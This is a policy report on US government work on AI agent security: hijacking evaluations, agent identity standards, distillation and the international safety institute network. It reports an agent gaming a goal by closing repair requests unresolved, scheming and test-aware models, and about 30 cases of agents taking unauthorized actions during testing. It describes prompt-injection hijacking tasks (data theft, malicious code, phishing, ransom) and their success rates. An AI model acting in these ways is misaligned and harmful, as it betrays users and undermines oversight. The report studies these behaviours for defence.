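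The evaluations NIST and CAISI have built only partly address the criticism. The government chose DualChem's subject, and the AI Technology Evaluation uses questions that developers didn't write. In both cases, the company under test did not choose the tester. But DualChem covers only one field, and the AI Technology Evaluation doesn't yet test safety.

Garcia and Siegel Singh's fee structure is opt-in, so developers could decline to take part, as they can with CAISI's voluntary agreements. Private auditors would also lack the classified knowledge that CAISI can get from other agencies, so they could more easily replace CAISI on questions about reliability or privacy than on questions about weapons.

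The clearinghouse would also need a standard for its auditors to meet. AI 800-2 is an obvious starting point, but it covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST would have to finish it first.

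## What is CAISI doing on standards and security for AI agents?

CAISI began working on AI agents before the Action Plan, which doesn't mention them. Besides Lutnick's instruction on the security of AI systems, the work has a legal basis in a federal statute under which NIST supports research and best practices for AI, including how well AI systems resist attack. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which CAISI issued on 8 January, cites this statute but not the Plan. CAISI's argument in the notice that security failures could put businesses and consumers off agents does, however, fit the Plan's aim of getting more people to use AI.

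### Why agents are harder to secure than chatbots

In its January request, CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as one that can delete a company's files. This excludes a chatbot that only searches the files to answer a question.

Much of the difficulty comes from the access that agents need. A landlord who wants an agent to book plumbers has to let it into his email and calendar, and perhaps his bank account. If a stranger tricks the agent, it acts with the landlord's own access, whereas a tricked chatbot gives him a bad answer that he can ignore. Some of the agent's actions are permanent, such as emailing his bank details to someone, so CAISI asked companies how far they had got in developing ways to undo what an agent does.

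NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that hijacking is possible because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with emails, files and web pages in a single input. Programs that can't tell commands from data are a long-standing security problem. Agents have the same problem with ordinary language, where a command can look like any other sentence.

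CAISI also asked about two risks that can arise without a hidden instruction. A model may have a backdoor, or a model nobody has tampered with may pursue the wrong goal. For example, if the landlord tells his agent to reduce the number of open repair requests, the agent might close them without calling a plumber.

### The work so far

| Date | Work | Who did it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | Post on testing agents for hijacking | The center, then called the AI Safety Institute | Published, updated December 2025 |
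| 8 January 2026 | Request for information on agent security | CAISI | Comments closed 9 March |
| Early 2026 | Study of a public red-teaming competition | CAISI, UK AISI, the company Gray Swan and several developers | Published |
| 5 February 2026 | Concept paper on agent identity and authorization | NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) | Draft |
| 17 February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | CAISI, with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Under way |
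| 18 May 2026 | AI 800-5, a summary of answers to the January request | CAISI | Published |
| October 2026 | Ten practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation | CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Published |
| 27 October 2026 | Ten design tenets for agent identity systems | NCCoE staff and a co-author from MITRE | Published as a blog post |

CAISI has mostly contributed testing and consultation. The NCCoE, which builds example security systems from commercial products, is doing the detailed work on identity. The two efforts are closely related, and NIST told people who wanted to influence the Initiative to respond to both the January request and the concept paper, but progress on identity isn't evidence of what CAISI's staff have done.

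### How a hijacking evaluation works

The 2025 tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulations by researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Its four settings are an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting such attacks in earlier AgentDojo results.

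Each test combines a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. In the landlord's case, the user task is booking the plumber, and the injection task is sending off the tenants' bank details. If the agent sends the details, the test counts as a successful hijacking, even if the agent also books the plumber. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent is hijacked.

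CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the tests and adding injection tasks. The new tasks tested whether the agent could be made to run a program from an untrusted source, send out the user's data in bulk, or email personalized phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often did each of these.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the British institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this particular model, using a random part of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time. Its success on the held-back tasks showed that it didn't depend on one situation, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The 11 percent figure alone would have understated the model's vulnerability to an attacker who writes new attacks for it.

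CAISI measured five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but this average can also mislead because the rates varied widely. Stealing the files, for instance, succeeded less often than running a malicious program. An attack that rarely succeeds can still do more damage on average. For example, one that works one time in twenty and costs a company $200,000 does an average of $10,000 of damage per attempt, while one that works nine times in ten and costs $1,000 does $900.

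### Why one attempt is not enough

An attacker whose email fails can usually resend it easily, so CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. As with o1's ten tries at each hacking challenge, repetition quickly raises the chance of at least one success. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

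| Chance that one attempt works | Chance that at least one of 25 works |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 57% | Over 99.9% |

A test with one attempt would therefore make an attack that works 5 percent of the time look like a minor weakness, although an attacker who sent one email a day would probably succeed within a month.

The last row also shows that CAISI's attacks varied widely in how often they worked. If each had worked 57 percent of the time, the average after 25 attempts would have been almost 100 percent, not 80, so some must have failed nearly every time. For example, if the five tasks had success rates of 95, 93, 90, 6 and 1 percent, the average would be 57 percent for one attempt and 80 percent for 25, and most of the increase would come from the two tasks that looked safe on one attempt.

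Twenty-five attempts is a fair test of an agent that nobody monitors. A company that notices the first strange email can block the sender, so its risk is between the two figures.

### The red-teaming competition

CAISI's 2026 study used a much larger group of attackers. Gray Swan, a company that runs security contests for AI, invited the public to try to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI helped design the analysis and will receive data from the contest, including the attackers' strategies, for use in its own tests.

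At least one attack succeeded against every model, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. A model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would have failed about twice.

The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, consistent with CAISI's earlier finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is also the most secure. NIST's post gives no success rates for individual models, so buyers can't use it to choose between them.

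Some families of attack worked across many models and situations. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weak models will therefore make it look more secure than it is. So testers need people or software to keep looking for new attacks, as CAISI's software did for the assessment of GLM-5.2.

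### What a standard for agents would specify

Testing shows which agents are easy to hijack, and standards would give companies ways to limit the damage. For example, a property company might have an agent that handles repairs for one of its managers. An identity standard would give the agent its own identifier, linked to the manager, so that records show when the agent, rather than the manager, booked a job. Rules on permissions might let it read the maintenance mailbox and book jobs until Friday, but not open the payroll system. Logging would record each action, and interoperability would let the same agent work with any plumber's booking system.

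Many users do none of this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, which means nobody can later prove who did what. Others give agents long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and are often left unprotected in files and logs.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed applying existing standards to these problems. The table lists the candidate standards alongside the gaps that NIST and others have described.

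| Element | Existing standards or protocols | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | SPIFFE, which issues identities to software; OpenID Connect, used for logins; SCIM, for creating and removing accounts | A settled way to recognize consumers' agents |
| Permissions | OAuth 2.0, which grants limited access without a password; NGAC, for detailed access rules | Widely used permissions precise enough for an agent that picks its own steps |
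| Logging | None of the candidates is mainly about logging | Mature standards for recording and monitoring what agents do |
| Interoperability | Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data | Settled rules for agents that work with each other across organizations |

NIST warns that people who are asked to approve too many agent actions start clicking "allow" without reading. A manager may check three requests a day but probably won't check two hundred. Human approval therefore works best when an agent's permissions are already narrow and only expensive or irreversible steps need approval.

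The ten tenets of October 2026 develop this approach. They call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access. They also separate an agent's permissions from its decisions, so that a hidden instruction that changes what the agent tries to do doesn't change what it is allowed to do. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

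The tenets are still far from the planned final product, a practice guide with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis.

### Who writes voluntary standards

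Private organizations write most technical standards in the United States. One of them, the OpenID Foundation, is a nonprofit that has maintained standards for logging in to websites for nearly two decades. A group of its members who work on identity for AI answered CAISI's request with *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

NIST's role is to find the gaps, bring people together and publish voluntary guidelines that the private bodies can use. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers three areas: standards led by industry, open protocols maintained by their users, and research on security and identity. The National Science Foundation funds some of the work on open-source protocols. CAISI also planned sessions from April 2026 on what keeps particular industries from adopting agents, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards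 Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

International bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE are also developing AI standards. Countries take part in ISO/IEC through national bodies, and Japan's body for AI standards answered CAISI's request. The Initiative aims for American leadership in these organizations, which would help American companies if their designs became international standards.

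A voluntary standard can still become hard to avoid. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) expect courts to use a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers to require it. If a hijacked agent emptied a customer's account, for example, the customer's lawyer could ask why the bank hadn't followed NIST's guidance. For now, the Initiative imposes no duty on anyone, and the standards it is supposed to encourage don't yet exist. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* is therefore premature in claiming that the Initiative already turns agent risk into a compliance obligation.

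Wallsten and Oh Lam also worry about competition. Other companies will have to build around whichever agent identity design NIST favors, and several of the companies that answered were promoting their own. This is an argument for NIST to take its time, or at least to support designs that nobody owns.

### What respondents asked for

CAISI's request drew more than 80 substantive comments, most of them from companies and trade associations. The most common position was that NIST should add guidance on agents to its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took this view. CAISI's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting, and that security concerns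 are holding back adoption.

Respondents also largely agreed that a model's own defenses can't be relied on. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, such as a program that blocks any payment above a limit regardless of the model's output. Two responses cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defense got past it more than 90 percent of the time, which is consistent with the jump from 11 to 81 percent that CAISI found.

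Their other requests included:

- separate, verifiable identities for agents, which a company can revoke at once;
- human approval for high-stakes actions, with Docusign giving the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract unchecked;
- shared benchmarks for agents and a public database of AI vulnerabilities;
- incident definitions that cover an authorized agent causing harm, which Anthropic and Microsoft said the federal ones don't;
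- example systems that companies can copy, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliable. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that means between ten failures a day and one every ten days. A power company could tolerate one failure every ten days for some jobs, but probably not ten a day.

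Trade associations wanted guidance to stay voluntary and flexible. One, ACT, warned that small developers could not follow rules written for companies with enormous computing resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, put more weight on the need for rigorous guidance in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), because the field is young and agents are hard to evaluate. *Agent Security RFI*, another response, warned that without mature frameworks companies will either hold back too much or press ahead until a serious breach forces a sudden correction.

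Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instead asked for more research on scheming, in which a model secretly works toward goals its developer didn't intend, and on models that behave differently when they recognize a test, according to its *All Governances Papers*. Access controls limit the damage such a model can do, but they don't detect the behavior.

### Standards and the incidents of 2026

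TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which their agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing. About half affected outsiders such as Hugging Face, so agents were already reaching other organizations' systems while NIST's work on identifying agents was at the comment stage.

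Faster work on identity would probably have helped the victims only a little. An identity standard depends on the operator to register the agent and on the agent to use its own credentials, which an agent that has slipped out of a test may not do. Booth and colleagues also left agents from untrusted outside sources, the kind the victims faced, out of their project's first phase. Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials on the victims' own systems would have helped more, because they limit any intruder.

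The October practices deal with these incidents more directly. According to ExecutiveGov, they cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and they guide developers through preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A NIST consortium task group on agents commented on the practices.

A TechRadar columnist who co-founded the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for the laboratories and not for the organizations their agents harm. He also points out that they treat a hijacked agent as one acting on instructions, which puts hijacking outside their definition of an incident. The distinction is reasonable for a developer looking for the cause, but a hospital whose records an agent has copied won't know at first whether an attacker directed the agent or the agent acted on its own, and it needs to take the same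 first steps in both cases.

CAISI and its partners published the practices about three months after the July incidents, helped by a workshop in May and an existing NIST framework for handling cyber incidents. The NCCoE took nearly nine months to get from its concept paper to the tenets, and it has not yet published the practice guide. Much of that delay is hard to avoid, because NIST depends on private bodies to finish the specifications. Companies can start securing their agents before all of this is done. NIST says short-lived, narrowly limited credentials are available now, and a company that still gives its agent an employee's password could switch to these.

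## What became of the tasks CAISI shares with other agencies?

CAISI is a partner or adviser on nine of its sixteen tasks under the Action Plan, all of them security work that it cannot finish alone. The table shows who leads each task and how far it had progressed by mid-November 2026. "No public sign" means outsiders could expect to see a result, but none has appeared. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the agencies have acted.

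| Task | Lead | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Center for sharing AI threat information | Homeland Security | Draft memo in February 2026; no public sign of a launch |
| Protecting American developers from theft and other threats | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies | Started, mostly by other agencies |
| AI in the work of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Started, with ten voluntary practices in October 2026 |
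| Federal playbooks for cyber incidents | None named; the playbooks belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Not established |
| Standards for high-security data centers | Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST | Not established |
| Intelligence agencies' standard on AI assurance | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Not established |
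| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | Not established |
| AI hackathon | Five agencies jointly | Not established |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier projects | None named | Not established |

The House Science Committee held a hearing on the Plan's progress on 14 January 2026, with Michael Kratsios as the only witness. The hearing's charter restated most of these tasks. It reported several results from the National Science Foundation, including up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, but no results from the shared security tasks. This is only weak evidence that nothing had happened, because the charter is a background paper and the committee oversees science agencies, not the military and intelligence agencies that lead much of this work.

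### Security tasks with few public traces

The White House wants DARPA's program partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defense. If a model labels a building in a satellite photograph as a missile store, an officer has to decide whether to trust the label. Interpretability research might show whether the model reacted to the building or to a shadow beside it. CAISI could help the program's work on robustness by contributing the hijacking attacks it has collected.

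CAISI could help choose the AI systems for the hackathon and grade the academics' results, but the Plan doesn't put any of the five agencies in charge.

The data-center standards have to protect against what the Plan calls "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". A commercial data center mainly has to keep out criminals, but the designers of a data center that meets these standards would have to assume that a foreign intelligence service might bribe a technician or tamper with equipment before delivery. Some of the standards might be classified, so a lack of published standards would not prove that the work had stalled.

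The intelligence agencies' standard would cover AI assurance, meaning the testing and other evidence that justify relying on a system. It would come under the agencies' existing directive on AI, and the Defense Department and CAISI would advise on it.

Gathering intelligence on foreign projects is secret by nature. CAISI could probably help most by providing technical judgment. If an agency learned that a Chinese company claimed a breakthrough for an unreleased model, CAISI could compare the claim with its own tests of that company's earlier models.

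There is more visible progress on incident response. The Plan calls for building AI expertise into the standards and equipment of response teams, including "fly-away kits", the portable gear that a team takes to a victim's site. For example, a team called to a hospital where an AI agent had altered patient records would need a way to preserve the agent's instructions and logs before anyone restarted it. The ten practices of October 2026 are a start on this task, but they are written for developers rather than response teams.

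In October, the council of federal agencies' security chiefs had a new working group on governing AI security and was preparing its second government-wide incident exercise, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. Neither development is evidence that CISA has changed its playbooks for cyber incidents.

### Copying a model through its answers

The Plan's action on protecting developers mentions hackers, insiders "and others". The government's public work has since concentrated on distillation, a threat the Plan doesn't mention. In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model.

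Suppose a company wants to make its model better at repairing software. It opens accounts to use a leading American model, sends it 100,000 broken programs, saves the repairs, and trains its own model to produce the same answers. This saves much of the cost of working out good answers. Measures that protect the American model's parameters from hackers don't prevent this, because the company never accesses them. Developers also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which nobody objects to.

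Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic attributed such campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and found more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two, so a limit on each account would probably not have stopped the campaigns. A developer has to notice that related questions are coming from thousands of accounts, and an attacker it blocks can still move to a competitor's model.

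In April 2026 Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He planned to share intelligence with American developers, including on the tactics used against them, and to help them build defenses, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

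On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Volume alone is weak evidence for that claim, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens. However, a few billion tokens of worked solutions from a better model could be far more useful for training than the same amount of ordinary text.

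Kratsios also argued that models built this way may be unreliable, and CAISI is well placed to test that. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker scores on unpublished tests could mean that it copied answers without learning the underlying skill, but contamination would produce the same pattern.

CAISI did not issue the September advisory, and neither it nor NIST appears to have published guidance on distillation. In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* had recommended exploring a defense framework led by NIST, along with sanctions and trade restrictions on the companies responsible.

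### The AI Cyber Defense Act

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced on 22 October 2026, would give NIST much of that role. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote it. According to MeriTalk, NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It would also set up an AI Cybersecurity Roundtable, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would write voluntary standards for using AI in defense.

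The two sets of standards have different deadlines. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, NIST would have until 28 August to begin talks with companies on protecting models and to establish the roundtable. It would have to publish the standards on defensive uses of AI within a year of establishing the roundtable. The standards on distillation would be due within a year after NIST and industry had "established" them, but the bill sets no date for establishing them. That omission is odd, given that three agencies say distillation is already happening on a large scale.

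Defining an attack may be the hardest part. A graduate student who trains a small model on 500 of a chatbot's answers is also distilling. If the definition is too broad, companies might block her, and if it depends on the number of questions from one account, it would miss the campaigns Anthropic described. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado 2026) raises a similar concern about another bill and argues for changes that would stop large-scale theft without discouraging legitimate research.

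The bill would bar businesses from helping write the standards against distillation if they or their parent companies are based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. This would exclude the companies accused of distillation. NIST could give the work to CAISI or to another part of the agency. The bill went to the House Science Committee.

Other proposals in Congress would give the work to different agencies:

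- The bill Maldonado criticizes, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the Commerce Secretary lead efforts to identify, publicize and punish foreign entities that distill American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, IAPS reported.
- The BLADE Act, introduced in August, would require the executive branch to identify the foreign entities behind illegal distillation, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).
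- A Senate bill would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

A July 2026 bill names CAISI. Its sponsors say that developers are usually the first to detect distillation but hesitate to coordinate with competitors because the law is unclear. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) explains that current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for AI threats. The bill would give developers a legal defense if they had cooperated in good faith and solely to address a covered AI security risk. The Office of Representative Whitesides lists CAISI, the NSA's AI Security Center and the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies through which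 developers could cooperate.

Even without the bill, CAISI could probably use its agreements to collect reports from each developer separately and warn the others.

### The center for sharing AI threat information

Companies in an industry such as water or finance use an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, to warn each other about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI ISAC would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry. For example, if a developer discovered criminals using hidden text to make AI agents approve false invoices, it could tell the center, which could warn hospitals and power companies that use agents. CAISI could explain how the attack works and which models it affects.

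The last detailed public account of the center's progress dates from 3 February 2026. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a "pre-decisional memo" was going through the agencies and that he knew of no completion date. Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry. They also wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to make the center good enough that companies wouldn't later set up their own.

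The existing centers have a case for doing the job themselves. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using them, and the Frontier Model Forum has also favored building on existing information-sharing bodies. WaterISAC, the water industry's center, showed in September that the channels work. Its *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed on the distillation advisory two days after the agencies published it. But a water utility can do little about distillation. It needs warnings about attacks on the AI it uses, and someone who knows AI has to find those attacks and explain them.

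CISA may have been short of people to set up the center. Andersen said in February that CISA was working to replace lost staff. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise on policy as it normally would. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that CISA was also missing from public discussion of the White House's new task force.

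Companies also face legal uncertainty when they share information. Homeland Security dismantled its old framework for talks with infrastructure companies in 2025 and replaced it in July 2026. The new framework drops the liability protection that companies valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The 2015 law that protects the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December 2026. A bank whose agent had leaked customer data would have good reason to consult its lawyers before disclosing the leak.

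AI companies also have no obvious place in this system, because AI isn't one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes an August 2026 proposal to make it one, with CISA in charge. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a fight over who would lead.

Meanwhile, the government has built something similar, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which opened on 14 July. The executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to form it with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It is meant to stop people from wasting effort on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", according to an official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Engineers from government and industry check each reported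 flaw, decide which are most urgent and work on repairs. In August CISA and the Treasury added software that screens reports for duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find in large numbers. If a model found a flaw in a bank's web server, the report would go to Gold Eagle. The planned center would be a better place to report a trick that makes the bank's AI agent send money to a stranger. But the two overlap enough that officials may see less need for the center.

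The White House task force may also take over some of the center's role. On 12 November its members discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed how to let infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

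### Faster or slower than CAISI's own tasks

Where the evidence allows a comparison, the tasks CAISI leads moved faster. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek ten weeks after the Plan came out, while Homeland Security had not opened the threat-sharing center after nearly 16 months. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce has also grown, from experts at six departments and agencies to participants from more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

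The comparison is limited because the status of six of the nine shared tasks is not established, and some of that work may be classified. CAISI also had a head start, since its predecessor was testing models before the Plan. Setting up a new organization with hundreds of possible members also takes longer than testing a model that anyone can download.

Gold Eagle suggests that shared work need not be slow. It also involved several departments, which the White House (2026) named as the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense, but it opened six weeks after the President ordered it and put the Treasury in charge. The threat-sharing center had a lead agency too, but the center was only recommended. This fits Jenny Marron's warning in July 2025 that agencies would find such tasks easier to drop. CAISI had no announced role in Gold Eagle.

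## What part does the United States now play among the world's AI safety institutes?

CAISI also works with other governments, mainly through a network that its predecessor helped found. On 20 November 2024 the Commerce and State departments opened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organizations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

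The US AI Safety Institute was the network's first chair. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, the members agreed to work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting tests, and wider sharing of information. They also agreed that a sound risk assessment needs, among other things, transparency and reproducible results. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from the United States. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told the meeting that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do".

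### One model, three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks in the weeks before the launch. The benchmarks were easy for a model of that size, but the institutes mainly wanted to know whether three teams would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores, in percent.

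| Team | School mathematics | Reading comprehension | Method on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

Singapore's first mathematics score was low because the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to extract the final number. If a limit cuts the model off before it states its result, a correct solution counts as wrong. The teams found the problem by sharing code and reading each other's transcripts.

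The nine-point gap on the reading test came from deliberate choices. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions to the model. The American and British teams each put their uncertainty at less than half a point, because these estimates cover chance and not the wording of the instructions. If the two teams had tested different companies' models, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference between the companies.

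### The change of posture in 2025

Members presented their next joint test in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the summit on the 11th that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House later quoted the speech in the introduction to the Action Plan. In June, Lutnick told CAISI to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

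The Plan has a chapter on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including the United Nations, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union. It criticizes burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' influence on facial recognition standards. The State and Commerce departments are to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The chapter doesn't mention CAISI or the network, where there was little Chinese influence to counter because China isn't a member. None of CAISI's sixteen tasks involves the network.

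In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) nevertheless justified CAISI's participation with the Plan's phrase about innovation, values and authoritarian influence. It replaced the White House's "international AI governance approaches" with "technical AI practices". The change made the aim fit a group of testers, and it probably gave CAISI's staff a reason for staying in the network that their superiors would accept.

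### Two joint tests with little American involvement

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the test presented in Paris, which examined whether a model's safeguards still work when the user doesn't write in English. Experts translated about 6,000 prompts, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaks, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

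The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States with input and analysis on a set of hacking tests that the UK ran. These were separate from the language tests. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the language tests, lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

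The United States was also missing from the test of AI agents that members published in July 2025, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* called the network's largest so far. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led part, in which two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid an attacker's instruction in a file, and some were innocent but easy to handle badly. For example, a user might ask the agent to post the messages in a file, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

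The larger model passed 46 percent of the time on average and the smaller one 23 percent. The best combination of model and risk reached 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier test of ordinary conversation. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because failing a harmless task through incompetence also counted as a fail. In English, the agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks this way. With only 156 tasks, chance alone can also move a pass rate near 50 percent by about eight points either way.

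The institutes also tested whether a model could replace a human grader. Two models graded the same transcripts as people did, and their grades differed from the human ones about 23 and 28 percent of the time. The models were usually too lenient. One typical mistake was passing an agent that had started a criminal task and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both models were stricter than the human graders, which is another reason for people to check CAISI's Chinese-language censorship scores.

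For the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on sets of hacking challenges, including Cybench, which the Americans had used on o1. Doubling the text an agent could use on each task produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so some of those failures may be poor evidence of the models' abilities.

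CAISI had relevant experience to offer, because France contributed 13 tasks from AgentDojo, which CAISI's predecessor had used in its hijacking tests. The United States hadn't left the network, though. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists the country among those represented at the network directors' meeting in Vancouver that month, where members published the results.

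### A new name and a British coordinator

CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

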